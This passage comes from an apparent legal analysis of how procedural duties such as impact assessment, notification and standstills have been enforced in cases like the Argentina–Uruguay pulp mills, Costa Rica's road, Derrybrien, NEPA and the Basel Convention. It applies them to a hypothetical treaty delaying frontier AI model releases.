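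But B may find it hard to use this article. Under Article 14, A may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and a developer would probably want to keep much of its work on a frontier model secret. If the states disagree about whether a suspension is appropriate, Article 19 gives them six months to agree on a way to settle the dispute. After that, either can demand a fact-finding commission, but they need only consider its recommendations in good faith. The UN General Assembly merely "took note" of the Prevention Articles (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*).

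### The test for an interim order

If a state ignores a standstill, its neighbour can ask a court for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the court decides the case. The ICJ confirmed in *LaGrand* that its provisional measures are binding. In March 1999, a day after Germany applied, the Court had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent Walter LaGrand's execution. Arizona executed him the same day.

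The International Court of Justice set out the test in its 2013 order in the road case. The Court must appear, at first sight, to have jurisdiction. The applicant's rights must be plausible, and the measures it requests must be linked to those rights and must not prejudge the final decision. Those rights must also face a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice before the Court gives judgment. Argentina and Nicaragua both failed to show such a risk.

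### Two refusals by the International Court of Justice

On the day it sued, Argentina requested provisional measures that would make Uruguay suspend the permits for both mills and stop the building work. It argued that if construction continued, its right to the treaty procedure would be "lost forever" and the choice of site would become a fait accompli. Uruguay replied that the cost of a suspension to the companies would probably endanger both projects. It described the mills as the largest foreign investment in its history and expected them to add more than $350 million a year to its economy.

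On 13 July 2006 the International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request for an interim halt by fourteen votes to one, with Judge Vinuesa dissenting. It was not convinced that a breach of the treaty procedure would be impossible to remedy in the final judgment. Argentina also claimed that the treaty banned construction until the Court had ruled. The Court did not decide whether that claim was correct, but it was not convinced that a breach of such a ban would be impossible to remedy either. To obtain an interim halt, B would therefore have to show both that a standstill was still in force and that the Court could not repair the breach later.

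The Court also saw no imminent threat to the river. Argentina had not shown that the building work was causing irreparable damage, and the mills could not pollute the water until they opened. The companies expected to open them in August 2007 and June 2008. The Court left Argentina free to apply again if the facts changed, but by the time pollution became imminent, the companies would have nearly finished the mills.

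Nicaragua waited longer to request interim measures. It sued over the road in December 2011 and a year later suggested that the Court consider them on its own initiative, but the Court declined. On 11 October 2013 Nicaragua formally asked the Court to order Costa Rica to hand over an EIA, take emergency steps against erosion and stop building until the judgment.

The International Court of Justice accepted that Nicaragua's claimed right to receive an EIA was plausible. But it refused to order Costa Rica to provide one, because Nicaragua was asking for the same thing in its main case, and granting it early would prejudge the result. The Court found the other two measures Nicaragua requested sufficiently linked to its rights, but refused them for lack of evidence. It thought the road's share of the river's sediment was too small to have a significant impact, as it did in its later judgment.

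The request was also less urgent than Nicaragua had believed. Costa Rica had announced that it would resume work before the end of 2013, but said at the hearing that work along the river would not restart before late 2014. The Court regretted that Costa Rica had not said so earlier, and unanimously refused the request on 13 December 2013.

Offshore Energy's *ICJ Finds in Favor of Costa Rica* reports that three weeks earlier, the ICJ had granted Costa Rica's request for new measures against Nicaragua in the companion case, over two new channels in the disputed territory. The Court ordered Nicaragua to stop digging and fill in a trench because the work could have changed the course of the river. Costa Rica could show an imminent physical change that would have been hard to reverse, whereas Nicaragua could show only a missing study and a small amount of sediment.

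### Orders to cooperate or limit the work

States have had more success under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows interim measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to protect the parties' rights. While the arbitral tribunal for a dispute is being set up, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can order these measures if the situation is urgent.

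In 2001 Ireland used this procedure against Britain over a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from spent nuclear fuel. In *The MOX Plant Case*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2001) recorded Ireland's complaints, several of which were procedural. Ireland said Britain had not properly assessed the plant's effects on the sea, had refused to share information, and had authorised the plant while a dispute about that information was pending. It asked the tribunal to suspend the authorisation or otherwise prevent the plant from opening.

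The tribunal ruled on 3 December, 24 days after the request and 17 days before the plant was due to start. It declined to stop the plant because it did not find the situation urgent enough in the short time before the arbitrators took over. But it ordered both states to begin consultations "forthwith", exchange further information, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution as appropriate, according to the text a British minister gave Parliament in Hansard (2001). Each state had to report on its compliance by 17 December.

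Unlike Argentina, Ireland therefore quickly obtained an order to consult. But the order did not halt the project, so Britain could start the plant while the talks continued.

Malaysia obtained somewhat more against Singapore, which was reclaiming land from the sea near their border. The blog post *Land Reclamation dispute between Malaysia and Singapore* (2003) quotes Malaysia's request to suspend all current reclamation in the area. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003), the request was dated 5 September 2003 and the tribunal ruled on 8 October.

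The tribunal did not suspend the works, but it told the two states to appoint independent experts, who would have a year to study the effects and propose remedies. Meanwhile, it barred Singapore from reclaiming land in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*, welcomed an order that matched its own offers and let all its works continue. In 2005, after the experts had reported, Singapore agreed in a settlement to change the design of part of the project. The joint study came while Singapore could still alter the plans, which may be why it achieved more than Costa Rica's late reports on the road.

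A special chamber of the same tribunal went furthest in a dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire over oil-bearing seabed. Côte d'Ivoire asked it to halt all of Ghana's oil activity in the disputed area. In April 2015 the chamber banned new drilling but let existing drilling continue, because stopping it would have cost Ghana heavily and idle equipment might have harmed the sea. The case was about who owned the seabed, not about a missed consultation, and new wells would have permanently altered what Côte d'Ivoire might turn out to own. Still, a court could apply a similar compromise to AI by letting a company keep running an existing model but forbidding it to train the next one.

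### The advantage of building first

In 2006 the ICJ declined to halt construction of the mills, partly because it thought it could remedy any procedural breach in its final judgment. In 2010 it found such breaches but refused to order the mill dismantled because they were only procedural. Each decision is defensible, but together they meant that the failure to consult never affected the mill.

The two tests favour the builder, one during construction and the other once the project is operating. A half-built mill pollutes little, so the neighbour can seldom show the imminent harm required for an interim halt. Once the mill is running, the neighbour must prove a substantive breach to have any chance of getting it removed.

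When the Court refused to halt construction of the mills in 2006, it warned Uruguay that it was building at its own risk and that the mills would not be a fait accompli, since a court might order their removal. The Court took the point about removal from its 1991 order in a dispute over a Danish bridge, where it had also refused an interim halt. The 2010 judgment made the warning much less worrying for a builder that has breached only procedural duties.

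The Court had good reason to be cautious about halting the mills. Its judgment took almost four years, and a halt of that length might have ended the projects even if Uruguay had done nothing wrong. Argentina would then have gained a veto through the lawsuit that the treaty did not give it. An order in 2010 to reconsider the permit would have avoided this problem and confirmed the Court's view that it could remedy the breach later.

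States could also agree by treaty to extend the standstill briefly, until a court has ruled on a request for interim measures. The ICJ took 70 days to rule on such a request in the mill case and 63 in the road case. The extension would have closed the gap between the end of the standstill and the first court hearing, provided the neighbour applied promptly. Some domestic courts go further and stop projects specifically because of a missed assessment.

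### A standstill for a frontier model

AI developers work much faster than the builders of mills and roads. The US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Suppose a company in A works at the same pace and is ready to release a model on 9 June 2026. The table shows when each procedure would end if it began that day and took as long as the rules allow or as the courts took in the earlier cases.

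| Event | Days | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Interim order, at the speed of the MOX case | 24 | 3 July 2026 |
| Interim order, at the speed of the mill case | 70 | 18 August 2026 |
| Company's next release | 153 | 9 November 2026 |
| Six-month limit in Article 8 | 183 | 9 December 2026 |
| All periods in the river treaty | 390 | 4 July 2027 |
| Final judgment, at the speed of the mill case | 1,447 | 26 May 2030 |

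If A observed it, a standstill with the river treaty's periods would be a strong restraint. It would delay the model by more than a year, over twice the interval between the two Claude releases. Even the six-month limit would end a month after the planned date of the next release. The company could not avoid the delay by releasing the successor instead if that model needed its own assessment and notice.

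The delay would depend on which activity the standstill covered. If it covered only release, A could have given notice on 15 May 2025, and the company could have trained the model while the 390 days ran. The company would lose no time unless the talks led to changes. If the standstill covered training, the company would have to wait to start training, and the ICJ's ruling on preparatory work would make it harder to begin early. A treaty would also have to define what counts as a new model, or companies could present successors as updates. Article 6 of the Prevention Articles requires a new authorisation for any "major change", and the International Law Commission gave the large-scale use of new technology as an example. It is unclear how much a model must change to qualify.

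A standstill does not limit what the company may eventually build, however long it lasts. On 4 July 2027, A could approve the model unchanged, though B would have had a year to argue for safeguards and prepare its hospitals.

If A ignored the standstill, a final judgment would come far too late. If the company kept releasing a model every 153 days, it would have released nine more by May 2030. Two releases are weak evidence of a developer's long-term pace, but even at half that pace it would have released four more. A declaration about the first model would then concern a product that few people still used, and a late assessment of it would reveal little about the current ones. The mill case was not unusually slow, since the road case took about as long, from 22 December 2011 to 16 December 2015.

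A court could issue an interim order before the next release, but B would have difficulty meeting the test for one. B would have its best chance if the company were about to publish the model's weights, because it could then argue that the harm was imminent and irreparable. It could ask the court to forbid publication and to order immediate consultations, which the tribunal ordered in the MOX case. Requesting the missing assessment as an interim measure would be risky if B also wanted one in the final judgment, because Nicaragua's request failed for that reason. B would also need evidence that this particular model could cause serious harm, which would be hard to get without an assessment.

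## Legal systems that stop or fine projects for missed procedures

Argentina and Nicaragua each proved that a neighbour had skipped a procedure, but neither obtained an order against the project. One explanation is that procedural duties have force only when a substantive duty backs them. EU law, US law and the treaty on hazardous waste provide a test of that explanation, because under each a missed step alone can halt an activity or cost the offender money.

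### A duty to undo the missed assessment

A 1985 EU directive requires member states to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before consenting to them. The directive did not specify what should happen to a consent granted without an assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Communities, the EU's highest court, addressed this in *Wells* (2004), a case about an English quarry.

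In 1984, Delena Wells bought a house on the road between the two halves of Conygar Quarry. The quarry had held a mining permission since 1947 but had long been idle. Work resumed briefly in 1991. The owners then applied for new conditions, which a recent law required for old permissions, and the government imposed 54 of them in 1997. Nobody considered whether the quarry needed an EIA, although the site was environmentally very sensitive. Wells asked the government to revoke or modify the permission, and went to court when she received no reply.

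The judges held that the new conditions amounted to a new consent, and that a member state must "nullify the unlawful consequences" of breaching EU law. National authorities must therefore do everything within their powers to remedy a missing environmental impact assessment, which can include revoking or suspending the consent to carry one out. The state must also make good any harm the omission caused, but Wells did not have to prove harm to rely on the duty to assess.

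Britain objected that this would let one private person use a directive to deprive others of their rights. The Court of Justice of the European Communities replied that the state had the duty to assess, and that the quarry owners would have to stop work only because the state was performing that duty late.

The ruling leaves it to national judges to decide whether their own law allows them to revoke or suspend a consent, though that law must not make EU rights practically impossible to exercise. The claimant can agree to compensation instead.

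The court has allowed exceptions too. The case note *Are there exceptions to a Member State’s duty to comply* describes a 2012 case about a Belgian programme to limit nitrate pollution from farms. The programme had not been assessed, but annulling it would have put Belgium in breach of a different directive, so the court let the Belgian judges keep it in force until the authorities could replace it. In 2019 the court accepted that Belgium might temporarily keep two nuclear reactors running without a required assessment if closing them posed a serious threat of power cuts. A could make a similar argument about a model its hospitals had come to depend on.

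### The Derrybrien wind farm

The most expensive failure to follow *Wells* concerned a wind farm at Derrybrien, in the west of Ireland. The Irish authorities approved the first 46 turbines in March 1998 and an extension in November 2001. It was the country's largest wind farm project, built on mountain slopes where the peat was up to 5.5 metres deep. The developer's environmental statements did not examine whether the soil was stable.

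On 16 October 2003 the peat gave way during excavation. The slide disturbed 450,000 tonnes of peat, sent 250,000 of them downhill, and killed around 50,000 fish along 18 km of river, according to RTÉ's *ESB lodges planning application to decommission and remove 70-turbine Derrybrien wind farm*. The next month the authorities renewed the expired consent for the first two phases. The developer resumed work in 2004 without a new assessment.

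The European Commission, which enforces EU law, sued Ireland in 2006. Ireland argued that the directive's original list of projects did not mention wind farms, and that the peat extraction and road building it did mention were minor parts of the project. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008). It ruled that Ireland should have regarded these works as likely to have significant effects, given their scale, their location and the nearby river, and should have assessed them.

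The Court of Justice of the European Union also condemned an Irish practice called retention permission, which let a developer build first and then apply for a permission with the same effect as one obtained in advance. The court thought this might encourage developers not to check whether they needed an assessment, and held that legalising a project afterwards must remain the exception. The same problem could arise with the late assessment that B would seek, because A has little reason to assess on time if it is no worse off for assessing late.

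In 2010, Ireland responded by creating a procedure for retrospective assessment, called substitute consent. But the operator did not apply for it at Derrybrien, and the authorities did not start it themselves. The Commission sued again in 2018, this time asking for financial penalties.

The judges rejected Ireland's arguments that its own law restricted its power to start the procedure and that the old consents had become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019). The duty to assess also applied to the operator, because the state controlled it. The assessment had to cover the wind farm's effects since completion and its future effects, and could lead the authorities to amend or withdraw the consents. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* adds that an operator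 in this position may claim compensation from the state for its losses, which the state could owe on top of the penalties.

In *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of €5 million, plus €15,000 for every further day the breach continued. The court based these penalties on the seriousness and length of the breach and on Ireland's ability to pay. The Commission had asked for €12,264 a day and a lump sum that its formula would have put at about €5.6 million.

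Nothing happened at Derrybrien for eleven years after the 2008 judgment, but the operator applied for substitute consent nine months after the 2019 judgment. The national planning board refused the application on 4 February 2022. Agriland reported that the board called the environmental impact "clear, profound and unacceptable" and thought the remedial works could not mitigate it. On 16 March, the operator's parent company, the state-owned electricity supplier ESB, decided to close the wind farm permanently.

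Ireland had paid €15,980,000 by December 2022, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2022). The last instalment was €1,245,000 (Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage, *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*). The total of €17,225,000 equals the lump sum plus 815 days of penalties, up to the day of the board's decision.

The Commission accepted the decision as full compliance, although the turbines were still standing then. An approval based on a proper assessment would presumably have ended the fines too. The fines therefore forced Ireland to assess the project, but the project closed because of the board's view of the damage.

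Removing the wind farm is taking longer. The county council ordered the operator to stop in August 2024. In July 2025 the operator applied to take down the 70 turbines but leave their concrete foundations and about 17.5 km of tracks. The planning authority was due to decide on the foundations by 28 January 2026, according to Coimisiún Pleanála's *Case reference* (2025). The closure also had an environmental downside, because the island of Ireland lost about 1 per cent of its wind power capacity, according to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines*.

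The daily fine may also have been too small to make delay unprofitable. If the turbines ran at 30 per cent of their 59.5-megawatt capacity and the electricity sold for €70 per megawatt-hour, they earned about €30,000 a day, twice the fine. ESB's subsidiary kept the revenue, and a government department paid the fines.

### What the landslide changes

The Derrybrien project caused harm, but the finding of breach did not depend on the landslide. The judges asked whether, when Ireland approved the works, they were likely to have significant effects, much as the International Court of Justice did with Costa Rica's road.

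The Court of Justice of the European Union also did not find that the missing assessment had caused the slide. Ireland blamed the construction methods and said that no assessment could have anticipated the problem. The Court did not rule on this, but it described soil stability as fundamental wherever excavation is planned. A proper assessment would at least have examined soil stability, although the developer might still have dug in the same way.

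The landslide may have mattered more to the penalties. *Environmental impact assessment*, the Commission's announcement that it was returning to court, blamed the construction for an "environmentally devastating landslide", which could have influenced how serious the judges thought the breach was. But they did not calculate the fine from the damage, unlike the International Court of Justice, which put a price on the trees Nicaragua had felled. Derrybrien is therefore good evidence that a court can fine a state for a missed assessment without proof that the omission caused harm. It is weaker evidence that a harmless project would have closed, because the board based its refusal of consent on the project's actual effects.

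### American courts and the permit

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970, sets no substantive limit on the harm a project may do. Federal agencies must study the significant effects of certain projects they build, fund or approve, and identify feasible alternatives, as Justice Kavanaugh explains in the opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court said that NEPA forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones, and held that the agency had to discuss ways of reducing the damage but did not have to adopt any.

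NEPA still has considerable force because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside unlawful agency decisions. If an agency approves a project without the required study, opponents can ask a court to cancel the approval, which would leave the company without a permit.

In 2005 the Department of Agriculture lifted its restrictions on a variety of alfalfa, a fodder crop, that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. The department had not done a full environmental study, so in 2007 a federal judge cancelled the decision and banned almost all new planting until the department finished one.

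In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the judge should not have added the ban. A NEPA violation does not automatically justify an injunction, which is a direct order to stop. The claimant must show that the injury is irreparable, that money would be inadequate, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest justify an injunction. But Monsanto had not challenged the cancellation, so the old restrictions remained in force. By the time the department finished its study in December 2010, the missed procedure had prevented new planting of the crop for almost four years. In January 2011 the department made the same decision as before and lifted the restrictions.

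The Supreme Court had already made temporary injunctions harder to obtain in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the Navy for training with sonar off California without preparing a full environmental study, because they feared the sonar would harm whales and dolphins. The Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. It lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged because it gave military readiness more weight than the possible harm to the animals. A government that treats frontier AI as a military asset could expect similar deference from its judges.

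Cancelling a permit also does not always stop the activity. In 2020 a judge cancelled the Dakota Access oil pipeline's federal permit to cross under a lake because the agency had not done a full study, and ordered the owners to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the cancellation in 2021 but overturned the order to empty the pipeline because the judge had not applied the test from *Monsanto*. The agency chose not to enforce its rights, so the oil kept flowing without a valid permit.

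In 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies still more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*, a lower court had blocked an 88-mile railway in Utah that would mainly carry crude oil. The justices reversed that decision 8–0, according to *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). They held that the agency did not have to consider the extra oil drilling at one end of the line or the refining at the other.

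The Court also said that a NEPA violation does not always require judges to cancel the approval while the agency does further analysis, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. The Court suggested that a flawed study may not justify cancellation unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after a better study. Challengers may therefore have to argue about what the agency would have decided, the same difficulty B faces in seeking restitution. But the agency in the Utah case had written a study of more than 3,600 pages, and judges may be less forgiving of an agency that wrote none.

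A critic writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The critic accuses some lower courts of turning NEPA's purely procedural duty into a powerful weapon against infrastructure, and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. By this account, a duty that sets no substantive limit on projects still defeated major ones for decades.

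### Taking back hazardous waste

The *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) shows that states can agree to block an activity until a required procedure is complete. The exporting state must notify the states of import and transit in writing, or have the exporter do so. The exporting state may not let the shipment start until the importing state has consented in writing.

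Under Article 9 of the Basel Convention, a waste shipment is "illegal traffic" if it lacks notification or consent, if the exporter obtained consent by fraud, or if its contents differ materially from the documents. If the exporter or the producer of the waste is at fault, the exporting state must ensure that they take the waste back, or take it back itself. The state has 30 days after learning of the illegal traffic to do so, unless the states involved agree on another period. If a return is impracticable, it must arrange another form of proper disposal.

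The importing state does not have to show that anything leaked. If it never consented to the shipment, sending the waste back puts it where it would have been if the exporter had obeyed the rules, so the International Law Commission's objection to excessive restitution does not apply. Article 9 of the Basel Convention also requires that all the states concerned be notified. If nobody told a country on the route, the shipment is illegal even if the importing state agreed to it, and the duty to take the waste back can still apply.

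The treaty also requires the exporting state to ensure the return of a lawful shipment if the parties to it cannot complete it as the contract provides or arrange sound disposal elsewhere within 90 days, according to AFED, an Arab environmental organisation. But only illegal traffic counts as criminal. Every party to the treaty must take measures to prevent and punish breaches, according to the treaty text in the Global Health and Human Rights Database.

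The Basel Convention is weaker on enforcement. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if both states agree. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent 103 containers to the Philippines labelled as plastic for recycling, and inspectors found household rubbish in many of them. The Philippines asked Canada to take them back. Canada said at first that it had no legal power to make the company do so. It collected the remaining 69 containers in 2019, after the Philippines had recalled its ambassador. The Philippines could base a clear demand on the written 30-day rule, but Canada took years to meet it.

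### Which features make a missed step costly

| | EU assessment law | US environmental law | Basel Convention | River cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court with jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, over federal agencies | Only if both states agree | Yes, by earlier consent |
| Who can bring a case | The Commission, member states and affected people | People and groups with a sufficient injury | States | States |
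| Effect on the permission | Authorities must suspend or revoke it if necessary, within the limits of national law | Courts can cancel it | The shipment is illegal | None |
| Penalty without proof of harm | Yes, usually after a state ignores a first judgment | No | National penalties for illegal traffic | None |
| Consequence written into the law | No, judges developed it | Yes, in a general statute | Yes, the waste goes back | No |

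The International Court of Justice had jurisdiction over Argentina's and Nicaragua's disputes, so jurisdiction does not explain why they obtained so little. Nor do fines explain the difference, since American courts do not fine agencies under NEPA.

The EU, US and Basel rules all require permission for the activity, and that permission is valid only if the procedure was followed. If a court suspends a quarry owner's consent, the owner has no right to dig. Uruguay, by contrast, kept its right to build even though it had missed procedural steps.

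A procedural duty can bind without a substantive duty to support it. A rule that makes permission depend on an assessment doesn't limit how much a project may pollute, but it can still hold the project up. In the alfalfa case, a missing study halted new planting for years without any finding that the crop was too dangerous. But the procedure affected only when the department could decide. Stopping a project permanently requires someone with both the power to refuse it and a reason to do so, as the Irish planning board had.

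### Options for an AI treaty

States can write such consequences into a treaty on AI. Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility gives special rules priority over general rules, so a treaty could provide remedies that B could not obtain under customary law.

The Basel approach would be the easiest to adopt because it does not need a court. If a company trained a frontier model without an assessment and notice to the other parties, the treaty could require its state to suspend the model's use within 30 days and forbid publication of the weights until the procedure was complete. Another state would not have to prove harm, or what the company's state would have decided after a proper assessment. The main weakness is that published weights, unlike a shipment of waste, cannot be taken back. The duty would therefore have to apply before release, and other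 states would need a way to find out about the training.

States could also promise that their own laws will require a licence for training and void any licence granted without an assessment. A's courts could then stop the company, as American courts can stop a builder. If the treaty let foreigners sue, B's hospitals could bring the case themselves. This would work only where courts are independent, and judging by *Winter*, even independent judges may defer to a government that cites national security.

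Whichever approach they chose, states would have to define what an assessment covers. Under the reasoning in *Seven County*, A might study only the direct effects of training, such as electricity use, and leave out what criminals could later do with the model. To close that gap, the treaty would have to expressly include misuse by others.

A clause giving a court jurisdiction would be harder to negotiate because the United States and China are wary of the International Court of Justice. They might be more willing to accept a narrow clause that let the court decide only whether a state had made the assessment and given notice, and not whether the model was safe.

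EU-style fines on states would be the least realistic option. The Commission can deduct unpaid fines from EU money due to a member state, but an AI treaty would have no comparable budget. Trade restrictions could be a substitute. The Basel Convention, for example, forbids parties to trade hazardous waste with states outside the treaty. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to states that skipped the procedure, or keep models developed without it out of their markets. These measures would restrain A only if the other parties controlled something its developers needed.

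## Whether declarations and assessment duties change what states do

A state may respond to a declaration even if no court can fine it, perhaps because it needs its neighbour's goodwill or wants to avoid another lawsuit. Some evidence of this comes from the aftermath of the two river cases, from a treaty committee that handles missed cross-border consultations, and from research on whether assessments change decisions. All of it leaves some doubt about what governments would have done anyway.

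### Joint monitoring at Fray Bentos

The 2010 judgment contained no order against Uruguay, but the Court called in its reasoning for continued monitoring of the mill. On 28 July 2010, 99 days after the judgment, the two presidents agreed on a joint monitoring scheme. Under the scheme, set out in the United Nations' *Agreement signed by the Presidents of the Argentine Republic* (2010), a committee of two Argentine and two Uruguayan scientists would monitor the mill and everything else that discharged waste into the river. Uruguay's environment agency would take duplicate samples at the mill and give the committee one of each pair. The committee could visit up to 12 times a year, and the results would be public. The foreign ministers settled the remaining details in November after ten hours of talks, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay and Argentina implement “scientific” accord for joint monitoring*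 (2010).

The judgment clearly played some part. The United Nations' *Agreement by exchange of notes* (2010) shows that when the governments set up the committee on 30 August, they cited both the judgment and instructions their presidents had issued on 2 June. Dipublico's commentary *ICJ Decision Helps to End Environmental Dispute Between Argentina and Uruguay* credits the Court with helping to end the dispute. The Court had also ruled out demolition, so monitoring was probably the most Argentina could still get.

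But the governments had other reasons to agree. Protesters had blocked the bridge between the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú and Fray Bentos for three years, and Argentina hoped the deal would appease them, according to *Argentina, Uruguay strike deal over paper mill*, a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uruguay also had a new president, José Mujica, who had taken office seven weeks before the judgment. The scheme also covered Argentine factories, farms and towns, which the Court had not required, so it looks more like a bargain than compliance with the judgment.

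The judgment probably hastened and shaped a deal that both governments already needed. If so, the passage on monitoring was the useful part, and the declaration contributed little.

### What the monitoring found

Sampling began in June 2011, but the two governments published no joint results until late 2016. In 2012 Argentina accused Uruguay of "permanently obstructing" the monitoring, according to EcoAméricas (2012). El Cronista's *Sanguinetti* reports that a former Uruguayan president blamed Argentina for the delay and said the results showed no excess pollution. Argentina's foreign ministry (Cancillería argentina) alleged in *Violaciones de UPM al medio ambiente del río Uruguay*, among other things, that chromium and phenols in the mill's waste water had exceeded the limits by 400 per cent.

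The river commission's first joint summary (CARU, 2016) covered 50 visits up to July 2015 and recorded no breach for either substance in the industrial waste water. Argentina may have relied on other samples. CARU's later report, *Informe de incumplimientos normativos reportados en el monitoreo de los efluentes* (2025), covers 122 visits up to December 2021 and lists 12 breaches of the waste water standards. On another 10 occasions, the mill discharged more phosphorus or oxygen-consuming waste than the permitted monthly average. The highest phosphorus reading, in December 2016, was about 49 per cent over the limit.

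These figures could be too high or too low. The scientists treated one day's discharge as typical of the whole month, so the 10 high readings do not prove 10 breaches. But the count of 12 omits solid waste that the committee found several times before May 2014. The committee also arranged the date of each visit with Uruguay's environment agency beforehand (CARU, 2022), which may have given the mill a chance to prepare.

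The same scientists recorded 505 readings above the limits at the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side. Those limits are for drinking water and bathing, whereas the mill's are for industrial waste, so we cannot tell from the two totals which side pollutes more.

The monitoring led to one physical change. Because of the solids in the outflow, the mill got temporary screens in May 2014 and permanent ones from August. The committee found no more solids during the rest of the period covered by the first summary, but found some again in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Screens are a small improvement, but Argentina might have obtained them before the mill opened if Uruguay had consulted it properly.

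### Higher output and a new plant

In October 2013 Uruguay let UPM, the Finnish company that by then ran the mill, raise its annual output from 1.1 to 1.2 million tonnes. Reuters' *Argentina slams a decision by Uruguayan President Jose Mujica to increase production* (2013) reports that officials from both countries had met that week without reaching agreement. UPM had asked for 1.3 million tonnes, and Mujica described the smaller increase as provisional. Argentina said it would return to the International Court of Justice, and MercoPress (2013) reports that the threat seemed to have become official within two weeks.

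Uruguay raised the limit again in June 2014, to about 1.3 million tonnes, after the mill met extra environmental conditions. According to MercoPress' *Argentina on the war path against Uruguay following re-ignition of pulp mill* (2014), Argentina's foreign minister complained that Uruguay had unilaterally broken off the treaty's consultation procedure the previous October. He again promised to go to the Court, but Argentina never brought the case.

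This dispute comes closest to testing the Court's presumption that Uruguay would not repeat its conduct. Uruguay at least talked to Argentina before deciding, which it had not done properly in 2003 or 2005, and it gave UPM only part of what it wanted. But Uruguay ended the talks when it chose to, and no court has decided whether that was a second breach.

The same issue may arise again. In November 2025 UPM asked to produce 1.5 million tonnes a year, and the environment minister thought the plan broadly feasible, according to El Cronista's *Ministerio de Ambiente analiza el pedido de UPM para aumentar la producción*. He visited the mill with the secretary of the presidency in October 2026, according to Subrayado's *Alejandro Sánchez visitó planta de UPM, que solicitó ampliar su producción*. The secretary saw no need for a new environmental authorisation because UPM would stay within its existing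 permits, Mazzitelli reports in *UPM fuerza la máquina en Fray Bentos y busca 200.000 toneladas más*. That answers the question under Uruguayan law, but the 1975 treaty still requires Uruguay to consider whether the change could affect the river.

Argentina may have had more success upstream, at Paysandú, where HIF Global plans to make hydrogen and synthetic fuels. Uruguay had approved the site and was discussing the project with Argentina while waiting for the full impact study. By August 2026 the company had to find another site and do new studies, according to APFDigital's *Orsi informó que la Argentina retiró la denuncia por la instalación* (2026). Uruguay's president said that Argentina had withdrawn its complaint, but an Argentine federal prosecutor denied this, according to Goldman's *Justicia Federal argentina asegura que la denuncia contra HIF Global sigue vigente* (2026).

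If Argentina's objections caused the move, Argentina got through talks the change of site it had failed to get for the pulp mill. The 2010 judgment may have made Uruguay more willing to negotiate. But according to MercoPress' *Uruguay y Argentina buscan evitar que la planta de hidrógeno verde repita* (2026), both governments wanted to avoid repeating the pulp mill conflict. The memory of a three-year blockade could explain Uruguay's caution just as well as the judgment.

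### The road after the judgment

Costa Rica's known efforts to limit the road's damage began well before the 2015 judgment. *Ruta 1856* (Astorga Gättgens, 2012) mapped and classified the whole road so the government could plan environmental work on it. The government then worked on slopes and drainage, and a university team measured the erosion. Costa Rica (2015) submitted the team's second report, from November 2014, to the Court.

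Nicaragua had already sued by then, so the lawsuit may have encouraged this work, although the declaration came too late to do so. But Costa Rica also had domestic reasons to do the work, including a 2012 corruption scandal over the road contracts.

The road was still unfinished in 2019, and there is no known EIA of it from after the judgment. The lack of an EIA need not be a breach, because Costa Rica only had to do one for further works that risked significant harm to Nicaragua. Costa Rica may have stopped building because of the judgment, the scandal or a lack of money, so the road is weak evidence about the effect of declarations.

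### Three cases under the Espoo Convention

The Espoo Convention of 1991 is a treaty on environmental impact assessment (EIA) across borders, negotiated under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A party that plans a project likely to cause significant harm in another party's territory must notify that party, share its assessment and consult. An Implementation Committee examines alleged breaches and the Meeting of the Parties decides whether to endorse its findings, but neither can fine a state or halt a project.

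| | Bystroe canal | Ostrovets nuclear plant | Hinkley Point C nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of origin | Ukraine | Belarus | United Kingdom |
| Construction or consent | Construction began in 2004 | Construction began in 2013 | Consent in March 2013 |
| Parties' findings of a breach | May 2008 | June 2014 and February 2019 | February 2019, after a committee finding in 2016 |
| Result for the project | Continued | Continued, with reactors connected to the grid in 2020 and 2023 | Continued, and still under construction in 2026 |

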